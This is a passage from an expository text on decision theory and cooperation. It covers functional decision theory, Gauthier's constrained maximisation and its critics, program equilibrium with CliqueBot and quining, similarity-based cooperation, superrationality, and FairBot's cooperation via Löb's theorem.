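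Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of one agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoffs depend only on actions, yet the original agent always loses and other agents can win.

Another hard case is an agent with more computing power than his predictor. He can run her program to the end, so he knows what is in box B before he chooses. If he treats the contents as settled, he takes both boxes whatever he finds. She can't run his program to the end, but she can tell from the code that he reasons like this, so she leaves box B empty. His greater predictive power leaves him $999,000 worse off than a much simpler agent, whose program takes only box B and gets the million.

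The agent might resolve to take only one box even after calculating that it is full. The predictor would then have to establish that he will, and with limited resources she may manage this for one program but not for another that makes the same choice. The payoff would then depend on how the agent reaches his choice, which makes the problem unfair by the definition. The problem is still plausible, because real readers also find some agents easier to understand than others. A predictor who met the agent many times could learn his policy from his choices even if she could not analyse his code, which would bring the problem closer to a fair one.

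### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should choose as if he were determining the output of the mathematical function that his reasoning computes. He should expect the same output from anything else that computes this function or contains an accurate model of it. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 though neither affects the other. An agent who follows functional decision theory therefore compares taking only box B when it is almost certainly full with taking both boxes when box B is almost certainly empty, and he takes one. He does not consider the case in which he takes both while the predictor's model of him takes one. He also takes one box when both are transparent, and he pays the driver.

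The functional agent doesn't treat every correlation like this. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Deciding to smoke would then be evidence that one has the lesion, so on the standard evidential theory one shouldn't smoke. The functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not work by modelling his decision. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by imagining a causal agent who could bind himself in advance. Before the prediction, he would bind himself to take one box, because this would lead the predictor to fill it, but he would have no reason to bind himself not to smoke, because that wouldn't affect the lesion.

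Offers of this kind are also a reason to take one box when both are transparent. Causal and evidential agents would both commit in advance to taking one box if they had enough warning. A functional agent acts as he would have committed himself to act, without needing a warning or a way to commit. An evidential agent would even pay to be blindfolded, because he will take both boxes if he sees that box B is full, and the predictor knows this.

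In another of their examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless he pays her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that he will pay. A causal agent pays when threatened, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, and this makes him a safe target. A functional agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens him.

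If she mistakes refusers for payers 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the functional agent refuses even after he has received the letter. He would pay at any error rate above 0.1%.

To apply the theory, an agent must work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. This is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were some other number. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback. They argue, however, that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and that people manage well enough when they notice someone predicting them.

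### Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements

David Gauthier had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary agreements in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most at the time, so he breaks an agreement when he would gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with others like her, even when she could gain by breaking them. Gauthier argues that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser and to act like one.

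1. A rational agent chooses what best fulfils her present preferences.
2. The same standard applies to choosing a disposition, so a rational agent adopts the one that will bring her most, given the dispositions of other people.
3. People are translucent: others can often tell, though not always, whether they mean to keep an agreement.
4. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they recognise as constrained maximisers, and refuse to cooperate with people they recognise as straightforward ones.
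5. If recognition is good enough, constrained maximisers therefore do better on average.
6. An act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have.

It follows that keeping an agreement can be rational even when breaking it would bring more.

How good recognition must be depends on the payoffs and on the share of constrained maximisers in the population, r. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate. Let q be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser while he recognises her as one, and so he exploits her. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1.

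A constrained maximiser starts from this 1 point. With probability rp she meets another of her kind and they cooperate, which gains her 2 points. With probability (1 − r)q a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which loses her 1. Her expected score is

1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximiser gains 4 points whenever he exploits somebody, which happens with probability rq. His expected score is

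1 + 4rq.

Constrained maximisation is better if 2rp is greater than 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing both sides by 2rq gives the condition

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximisers | p must be more than this many times q |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers and that they recognise each other 80% of the time. If straightforward maximisers exploit them in 30% of their meetings, the constrained maximisers average 1.65 points and the straightforward ones 1.60. At 40%, the averages become 1.60 and 1.80. To come out ahead, constrained maximisers have to succeed in cooperating with one another at least twice as often as others exploit them, however common they are. The first few in a population of defectors need to be almost impossible to fool. A bigger temptation to defect also raises the minimum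 ratio, from two to four if defecting on a cooperator earns 9 points instead of 5.

In a 1975 paper, Gauthier had argued more simply that constrained maximisers, unlike straightforward ones, have some chance of cooperating. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that the gains from cooperation must also outweigh the losses from exploitation. The condition above allows for this, but it takes p and q as given, whereas later models include detection and disguise.

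Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, objects that other people's dispositions may change while an agent chooses her own, whereas the second premise assumes they stay fixed. He also describes a three-person dilemma in which exclusion fails. Two constrained maximisers who cooperate get 3 each even though the third player defects, and they would get only 2 if everybody defected. They therefore tolerate his defection, and he does better as a straightforward maximiser. If either of the two also became a straightforward maximiser, the other would stop cooperating, so both have reason to remain constrained maximisers.

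### Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

Most of the objections concern the last premise. Shelly Kagan noticed that Gauthier's original argument undermines its own starting point. It begins from the view that the rational act is the one that will bring the agent the most, and concludes that some acts are rational although they won't. If the initial view is true, the conclusion is false, and if the view is false, it doesn't matter that it implies we should adopt another. Gauthier later argued for his view of rationality directly.

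MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a constraining disposition could be. It might be a mechanism, like a hypnotic compulsion, that makes people keep agreements regardless of what they prefer at the time. Adopting such a mechanism can be rational, but the actions it later compels are not free, rational choices. Someone who had adopted it would have reason to get rid of it as soon as the other player had cooperated.

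The disposition could also be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. With the standard payoffs, a preference worth more than 2 points would be enough, because defecting on a cooperator brings 2 points more than cooperating. Keeping agreements would then be rational in the ordinary way. But it would no longer constrain anyone's pursuit of what they want, because cooperating would be part of what they want. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier should accept this second account.

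In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit argues against the view that acting on a disposition is rational whenever it was reasonable to acquire it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The victim protects himself by acquiring a disposition to ignore threats, whatever the cost. This is sensible, because there is no point in threatening someone who visibly takes no notice. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On the view Parfit rejects, the victim should refuse and die.

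Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later held that acting on the disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life better. Parfit therefore changed the story so that ignoring threats had once saved the victim's life, which made the disposition worth having overall. On Gauthier's revised view, the victim should still refuse the coconut, even though a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

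Gauthier could require instead that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting. The victim can then rationally hand over the coconut, but this weakens the case for keeping promises, because being trustworthy is no longer useful once the other side has done its part and nobody would find out about a broken promise. The hitchhiker who has reached the city is in this position.

Gauthier defended the victim's resolve to ignore threats even when this would be disastrous. He argued that any exception for such cases would have made the disposition less useful in advance. This is plausible against an opponent who can read the victim, since she could read the exception too and threaten him with a disaster.

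Parfit takes another case from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that these acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit answers that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the disposition already protects him and burning the manuscripts is only a harmful side effect.

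Lewis had argued similarly against Gauthier that, in nuclear deterrence, it can be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the actions it requires. Parfit thinks the policy requires only having the disposition.

It is difficult to have a disposition without acting on it when others can read how you decide. If the hitchhiker would abandon his disposition to pay on reaching the city, a driver who reads people well enough will notice this in the desert. Parfit can accept all of this, because the ordinary view of self-interest also implies that people should acquire useful dispositions. He denies only that it must then be rational to act on them.

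In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses the same distinction against Yudkowsky, who had written that a rational agent never envies another agent's mere choices, though Rachel seems to envy Irene's. Chappell answers that Rachel envies Irene's disposition rather than her choice. Rachel would do best if she had that disposition when the predictor filled the box and then unexpectedly took both boxes.

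Chappell adds that a demon might torture everyone above a certain level of rationality, and that nobody would conclude that stupidity is rational. Commenters on the essay replied that this demon punishes a way of thinking and not a choice, so how someone fares against him doesn't show which choices are rational. That reply works for the demon but not for Parfit's island, where the bomber cares only about what his victim would do. There, a defender of functional decision theory can say that refusing the coconut is part of a policy that prevented many other threats. Parfit and Chappell would agree about the policy but deny that this gives the victim a reason to die.

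### What counts as doing better

Schwarz makes the same complaint about functional decision theory, which he says closely resembles Gauthier's proposal. In his example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. People who refuse to pay seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse for that reason, because this person has already been blackmailed. The blackmailer in his example is extremely reliable, but she has to be more reliable than readers may expect. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an agent who follows functional decision theory refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

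Schwarz also questions whether functional agents do better. If two agents already face the same blackmailer's demand, the one who pays does better. If both can see a million dollars in box B, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. Functional agents do better only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent ends up in each situation. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime would count this. But if somebody offered good options to causal agents and bad ones to functional agents, the engineer would be wise to build a causal agent.

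One commenter replied that no decision theory could protect an agent from someone who punishes the theory itself. The commenter also argued that the situations in which causal agents do better can't occur if the predictor is perfect, because the blackmailer never writes to someone who would refuse. Schwarz answered that he meant predictors who are good but fallible, and that he would compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how agents come to face them. He granted that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, and that he couldn't prove his own test was the right one.

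He gives another example in which the policy itself seems to do badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so he has a child and is miserable. A causal agent in his place would also exist and be happier.

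Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about and leaving causal decision theory alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who values both players' points equally counts 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting if the opponent cooperates, and 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting if the opponent defects. Cooperating is therefore better for this player even when the opponent is certain to defect, which makes the player exploitable. MacIntosh's preference for cooperating with people who share it doesn't have this weakness. Vengefulness can similarly protect an agent from blackmail, since a vengeful agent would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than pay.

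The two sides disagree much less about how to design an agent than about what an agent should do once it sees that the box is full. In a program game, even a causal decision theorist should consider how the opponent will respond to a program when choosing it. A causal agent who could rewrite himself would likewise change his disposition to influence future predictions, but not on account of a prediction already made. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against causal decision theory because they think a correct theory of choice would not advise people to stop using it.

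### When each player waits for the other

Gauthier's argument requires constrained maximisers to cooperate with each other, but the rule "cooperate if the other does" doesn't guarantee that they will. Two players follow the rule whether they both cooperate or both defect, and it excludes only the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. This isn't a problem in the desert hitchhiker case, because the driver acts first and the hitchhiker later decides whether to pay. When both players move at once, something besides the rule has to determine whether they both cooperate or both defect.

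Reading an opponent's disposition accurately doesn't by itself settle whether to cooperate. Suppose a constrained maximiser sees that her opponent will cooperate if he expects her to. She then needs to know what he expects, which depends on what he has learned about her, and he has the same difficulty. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* notes that Gauthier's condition is more demanding than he suggests for a related reason. The players must be able to detect each other's dispositions, and how well each can do this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The players will cooperate if both expect cooperation and defect if both expect defection, and in either case their expectations will be correct.

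A constrained maximiser written as a program needs a rule for deciding whether to cooperate. It can't simply simulate its opponent, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. It could instead use CliqueBot's rule, or search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. If both programs search for such a proof, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, can show that they will cooperate.

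### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote such players as programs, and one of them, the reciprocal cooperator, is less cooperative than Gauthier's. It cooperates only if doing so is necessary and sufficient for the opponent to cooperate. It therefore cooperates with conditional cooperators and with copies of itself. It defects on unconditional defectors, because cooperating would not make them cooperate, and on unconditional cooperators, because they will cooperate anyway.

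The table gives the row player's score if all of them read each other accurately and conditional players manage to cooperate with one another.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
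| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than any of the others against the same opponent, and it can't be exploited. It does better than the conditional cooperator only against unconditional cooperators, where it gains 2 points by defecting. To get this gain, it has to know what its opponent would do if it defected. If it mistakes a conditional cooperator for an unconditional one, both defect and it loses 2 points. So when it can't tell which of the two it is facing, defecting is worthwhile only if the opponent is more likely than not to be unconditional.

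This creates a difficulty for Gauthier's project. According to a passage that MacIntosh quotes, a constrained maximiser cooperates in fair and nearly optimal ways whenever she can expect to benefit. She therefore cooperates with unconditional cooperators, since she can expect to benefit from doing so. But in Gauthier's argument the rational disposition is the one that benefits the agent most, and here the reciprocal cooperator's disposition brings at least as much as the constrained maximiser's and sometimes more. If there are unconditional cooperators, the argument that was meant to show that being moral is rational implies that exploiting them is rational.

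Danielson was willing to call the reciprocal cooperator moral. It gives up something for the benefit of others, because it could get 5 points by defecting on a player who is about to cooperate, but accepts 3 if that player's cooperation depends on its own. Critics object that a moral agent wouldn't take advantage of harmless people. The reciprocal cooperator defects on unconditional cooperators, gaining 2 points while the victim loses 3.

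One defence of exploiting unconditional cooperators, as reciprocal cooperators do, is that unconditional cooperators can harm others by sustaining unconditional defectors. In a population without reciprocal cooperators, defectors outscore conditional cooperators whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. Exploiting unconditional cooperators gives them a reason to become conditional, and if they all did, defectors would have nobody to exploit. This defence works only if the victims can change. Exploiting a player who will cooperate with everyone whatever happens only gains the reciprocal cooperator points.

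## Cooperating with identical or similar programs

A conditional cooperator must predict which opponents will cooperate in return, and the easiest opponent to predict is an exact copy of itself. Two copies that read each other receive the same input and follow the same instructions, so they make the same move, and neither has to analyse the other's code to predict this.

### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the general framework. It starts from an ordinary base game, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, a computer lets every program read the others, and each program outputs a move or a set of probabilities for the moves. The base game then determines the payoffs. Let Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) be player i's expected payoff when the players submit the programs p₁ to pₙ. These programs form a program equilibrium if, for every player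 i and every alternative program q,

Uᵢ(p₁, …, q, …, pₙ) ≤ Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ),

where q takes the place of pᵢ. To make sure that every program produces a move, Tennenholtz uses a language without loops and imposes a heavy penalty for submitting a faulty program.

The idea is older than the name. Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates only with itself in 1984, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, arrived at one independently. Ariel Rubinstein discussed such programs in a 1998 book on bounded rationality. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and extended the analysis to games with any number of players. The name CliqueBot comes from LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. The program is very short:

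```
def cliquebot(opponent):
    if opponent == MY_TEXT:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 point if his new program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises. Either player would therefore lose at least 2 points by switching, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with an opponent that also cooperates.

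### How a program can refer to its own text

In Tennenholtz's version, each program can look up its own text as well as its opponent's. Howard's program receives only the opponent's, as Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners’ Dilemma*, explains. It can't store a complete copy of itself for comparison, because the copy would have to contain the line that stores the copy, and so on without end. It can, however, store a template with a gap in it and fill the gap with the template. Here is a version in the programming language Python:

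```
def clique(opponent):
    t = 'def clique(opponent):\n    t = %r\n    return C if opponent == t %% t else D'
    return C if opponent == t % t else D
```

The second line stores a template of the whole program's text, with `%r` marking where the template itself belongs. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The expression `t % t` replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of the template. This produces the program's exact text, which the program then compares with its opponent's.

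Programmers call this technique quining. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that it works in general. For any computable rule f with two inputs, there is a program e that responds to every input x as f responds to the pair (e, x). If f is "cooperate if the two inputs are the same, and otherwise defect", then e is a CliqueBot. Nakayama notes that there are infinitely many such programs, and they all defect against one another.

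### The folk theorem for program games

Programs that compare texts can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold him to if he makes his best reply to whatever they do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because an opponent who always defects leaves him with at most 1. Tennenholtz proves that any combination of strategies, including random ones, is the outcome of some program equilibrium as long as it gives every player at least his minimax payoff. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games.

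In Tennenholtz's construction, all players submit the same text. It lists each player's strategy and what the others should do to hold that player to his minimax payoff. Each program checks the other players' texts in order and punishes the first player whose text differs from its own. If all the texts match, it plays the strategy listed under its own player's number. Because the programs read each other before moving, they can punish a player even in a one-shot game, whereas players in a repeated game have to wait for a later round.

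The theorem covers some very unequal outcomes. Suppose the text has him always cooperate and her cooperate half the time. He averages 1.5 points and she averages 4. If he submits any other program, hers defects and he gets at most 1, so he does best to accept. The text could even have her cooperate only a third of the time, giving him 1 point and her 13/3. Press and Dyson's extortioner approaches this division in the repeated game as her extortion factor grows. Access to each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that it is fair, and the players still have to agree on one of the many texts that would work.

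### One added space

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, but one leaves an extra space at the end of a line. If each program looks up its actual text, as in Tennenholtz's version, the comparison fails, so both programs defect and each player scores 1 point instead of 3.

The self-quoting version can do even worse. If the extra space is outside the template, the program still builds the text of the original, without the space. It then cooperates with the original, but the original defects because the altered program's text differs from its own. The player who added the space gets 0 and the other gets 5, although the two programs have the same policy. Two copies of the altered program would defect on each other. Nakayama proves that for every program that recognises only itself, there is another program that computes the same function, has a different text and is exploited in this way.

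LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified his as a formula in the theory of computation, so the two programs would have defected on each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but would have to make sure that each of them cooperated with the extended version. LaVictoire and colleagues call this form of cooperation brittle, because two programs can cooperate only if their programmers anticipated each other.

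### Why a program can't simply compare policies

CliqueBot would be less fragile if it cooperated with any program that had the same policy, however it was written. No program can test for this in every case, even if all the programs submitted are certain to finish. This is because, for any computation, someone can write a program that runs it for as many steps as there are characters in the opponent's text, then cooperates if the computation has finished and defects otherwise.

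If the computation never finishes, this program has the same policy as one that always defects. If it finishes after exactly a million steps, the policies differ, but only against opponents whose text has at least a million characters. We could therefore use a perfect test for sameness of policy to determine whether any given computation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Nakayama derives the impossibility of such a test from Rice's theorem, the more general result that no program can decide whether the function another program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do.

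A program can still recognise some of the others that share its policy. Nakayama chooses a set of filler instructions that have no effect, and counts two programs as kin if both are the same original program with filler added at the end. Spaces at the end of a program would be a simple example of filler. A program can check for kinship in a finite number of steps, so a kinship-recognising program can cooperate with infinitely many variants of itself. But programs that are not kin still defect on each other. Nakayama also shows that no program can decide in general whether an unfamiliar opponent is a kinship-recogniser.

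Another approach restricts what players can submit. In van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program Equilibrium*, a strategy is a small decision tree. Each branch has a condition on what the players do, which may refer to the past, present or future. The method looks for "stable" outcomes rather than running the strategies. An outcome is stable if the condition on every branch taken is true. The method borrows from model checking, which engineers use to verify that a system with a finite number of states behaves as it should.

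| First player cooperates if | Second player cooperates if | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always) | the first player cooperates | both cooperate |
| the second player cooperates | the first player cooperates | both cooperate, or both defect |
| the second player cooperates | the first player defects | none |
| the first player cooperates | the second player cooperates | all four |

In the last row, each player's condition refers to his own move, so anything he does satisfies it.

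The wording of a condition no longer matters. A player who adds a double negation to "cooperate if she cooperates" gets the same stable outcomes as before, none of which has him cooperating while she defects. But the second row brings back the difficulty that Gauthier's constrained maximisers had. Two copies of CliqueBot don't have this problem, because comparing their texts gives a definite answer. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the method often finds several stable outcomes or none, and so doesn't determine which move a program should make. Their own programs search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Even finding out whether a stable outcome exists can be slow. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

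### Cooperating with opponents who are similar enough

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still know roughly how similar they are. They might know, for example, that both came from the same code base. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study games in which each player submits a policy that receives a single number measuring, possibly with noise, how much the two policies differ.

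In their main example, a policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the number it receives is at most that threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If one player's threshold is 1/2 and the other's is 3/4, the gap is 1/4. The first player cooperates if the error is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and the second cooperates with probability 1/2.

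If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both players always cooperate. If he lowers his threshold by a small amount x, he defects with probability 2x, because his threshold is lower and the gap he sees is wider. She sees the wider gap too, and defects with probability x. In this example, defecting on a cooperator earns 4 points instead of the standard 5, and the other payoffs are standard. His defections gain him 2x points and hers lose him 3x, so his score falls by x. The table shows the results for both sets of payoffs when she keeps her threshold at 1.

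| His threshold | He cooperates | She cooperates | His score, with 4 for defecting on a cooperator | His score, with the standard 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 3.08 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 | 3.125 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

If defecting on a cooperator earns 4 points, a player whose opponent uses a threshold of 1 can't do better than using 1 as well, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. With the standard payoffs it isn't, because the player gains by lowering his threshold to 0.75. The highest threshold that both players can then share in equilibrium is 2/3, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and averages about 2.56 points. A noisy signal of similarity can therefore support cooperation, but how much depends on the payoff for defecting on a cooperator.

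The kind of noise also matters. Without noise, two policies with thresholds of 0 would behave like two CliqueBots. But an opponent with a threshold of 0.4 could exploit a player with a threshold of 1, because the gap of 0.6 is low enough for the player to cooperate and high enough for the opponent to defect. With random error, the opponent can't do this without risk, since widening the gap always makes the other player somewhat more likely to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues also analyse errors that cluster around a most likely value, in a game where mutual cooperation is worth 2 points and defecting on a cooperator 3. In equilibrium, both players then choose the same threshold, no higher than that value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, neither player cooperates more than half the time.

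They also prove a folk theorem for these games. With a suitable measure of difference, even one that only takes the values 0 and 1, policies can support any outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff. Some of the measures needed for this are odd and may rate a policy as different from its own copy. A second theorem excludes such measures by assuming that the measure treats the players alike, that no policy looks more similar to another than its own copy does, and that high values reveal little about the other policy. The game must also be symmetric, with each move adding a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for both. If one player were getting less, she could submit a copy of the other's policy and do better. The threshold example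 meets the condition on payoffs, but the standard prisoner's dilemma does not, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

### Learning to cooperate with similar opponents

Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. They complicated the prisoner's dilemma by defining cooperation and defection as two mathematical functions. A network cooperates more the closer its outputs are to the first function, and defects more the closer they are to the second. Each network also receives a noisy measure of how much the two networks differ. Each player scores −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect.

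Training alternated between the two networks, adjusting each to score better against the other's current version. Starting from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. In all 26 runs at least one player scored below −5, and the average was −5.26. Cooperating with similar opponents improves a network's score only if those opponents already do the same, and a randomly initialised network is very unlikely to do so.

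In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. They all learned to cooperate when the measured difference was low and to move towards defection as it rose. When they then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was about −2.77, slightly more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' final scores were usually very close, differing by about 0.04 on average.

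These results come from a single artificial game. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning to distinguish copies from random networks may not prepare an agent for a trained but uncooperative opponent. Such an opponent could be much more similar to the agent than a random network is, and the agent might cooperate with it too readily. LOLA, a method that takes account of how the other agent learns, also found cooperative policies in this game, but less reliably.

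### Superrationality

Some people argue that two players who are alike can cooperate without reading each other. Anatol Rapoport made this argument in the 1960s, and Douglas Hofstadter later called it superrationality. In Howard's version, which LaVictoire and colleagues quote, two rational players who face the same problem with the same information will reach the same answer, just as two good students doing the same sum will. The only possible results are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is better, so both should cooperate.

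Superrational players sometimes cooperate only with a certain probability. If defecting on a cooperator earned 9 points, two players who had to use the same strategy would do best to cooperate with a probability of 70%. They would average 3.45 points each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, because each would sometimes receive the 9. With the standard payoffs, always cooperating is best.

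The standard objection is that one player's choice has no effect on the other's, so each does better by defecting. The comparison with the two students doesn't settle the matter. They agree because the sum has one right answer, but if this objection is correct, two good reasoners will also agree, and both will defect. A defender of superrationality would reply that a player can't count on being the only one to defect, since the other is reasoning in the same way. The same disagreement arises over replicas and Newcomb's problem.

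In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore raised a different objection, that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently. Otherwise, he wrote, the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore also considered programs that could exchange their code before the game, but he still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

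CliqueBot avoids the objection about different reasoners by checking whether its opponent is the same program and defecting if it isn't. The players who submit the programs don't have to resolve the argument about replicas either. Even a causal decision theorist should submit a particular CliqueBot if they expect the other player to submit the same one. But the players do have to agree on its exact text beforehand, which two superrational strangers would not need to do.

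## Cooperating with any program that can be shown to cooperate

CliqueBot defects on many programs that would have cooperated with it, because it looks only at their text. A program could avoid this by working out whether its opponent will cooperate, and cooperating if so. But if two programs try to find out by running each other, neither ever finishes, because each simulation starts another.

A program can avoid this regress in two known ways. It can search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, since a proof can cover the whole regress without running it. Or it can simulate the opponent most of the time and occasionally cooperate without simulating anything, which eventually ends the chain of simulations.

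### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev worked out how FairBot plays against itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reproduces his proof.

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with fairbot"):
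        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a statement of arithmetic can describe what a program does or what Peano Arithmetic itself can prove.

FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, because it cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate.

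It is less obvious what two FairBots will do. Each needs a proof about the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as they did for Gauthier's constrained maximisers. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write ⊢ φ if the system proves the statement φ, and □φ for the statement that a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

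In words, if the system can prove that φ is true provided that φ is provable, then it can prove φ outright.

By Löb's theorem, a reliable system can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can also prove. This is surprising, because one might expect it to be able to prove the implication for every φ. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

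Now take two FairBots, possibly written by different people. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the two programs' code, □A → B and □B → A. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
2. Therefore, if □A and □B are both true, A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" can be turned into a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
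4. Combining steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Peano Arithmetic can prove all of this, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate. They do not both defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default, so only a proof of cooperation can bring about what it proves.

Critch and colleagues explain the proof of Löb's theorem in words for programs of this kind. Their argument is roughly as follows.

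1. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that the proof exists. Putting the two together gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. A proof that both programs cooperate makes them cooperate. So if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate.
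4. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The derivation uses only what the programs do when a proof exists, so two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages. They don't have to search for proofs in the same system either. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot's axioms include the consistency of Peano Arithmetic and the other's include its inconsistency. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain the ordinary arithmetic that the argument needs, so the programs cooperate.

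### PrudentBot

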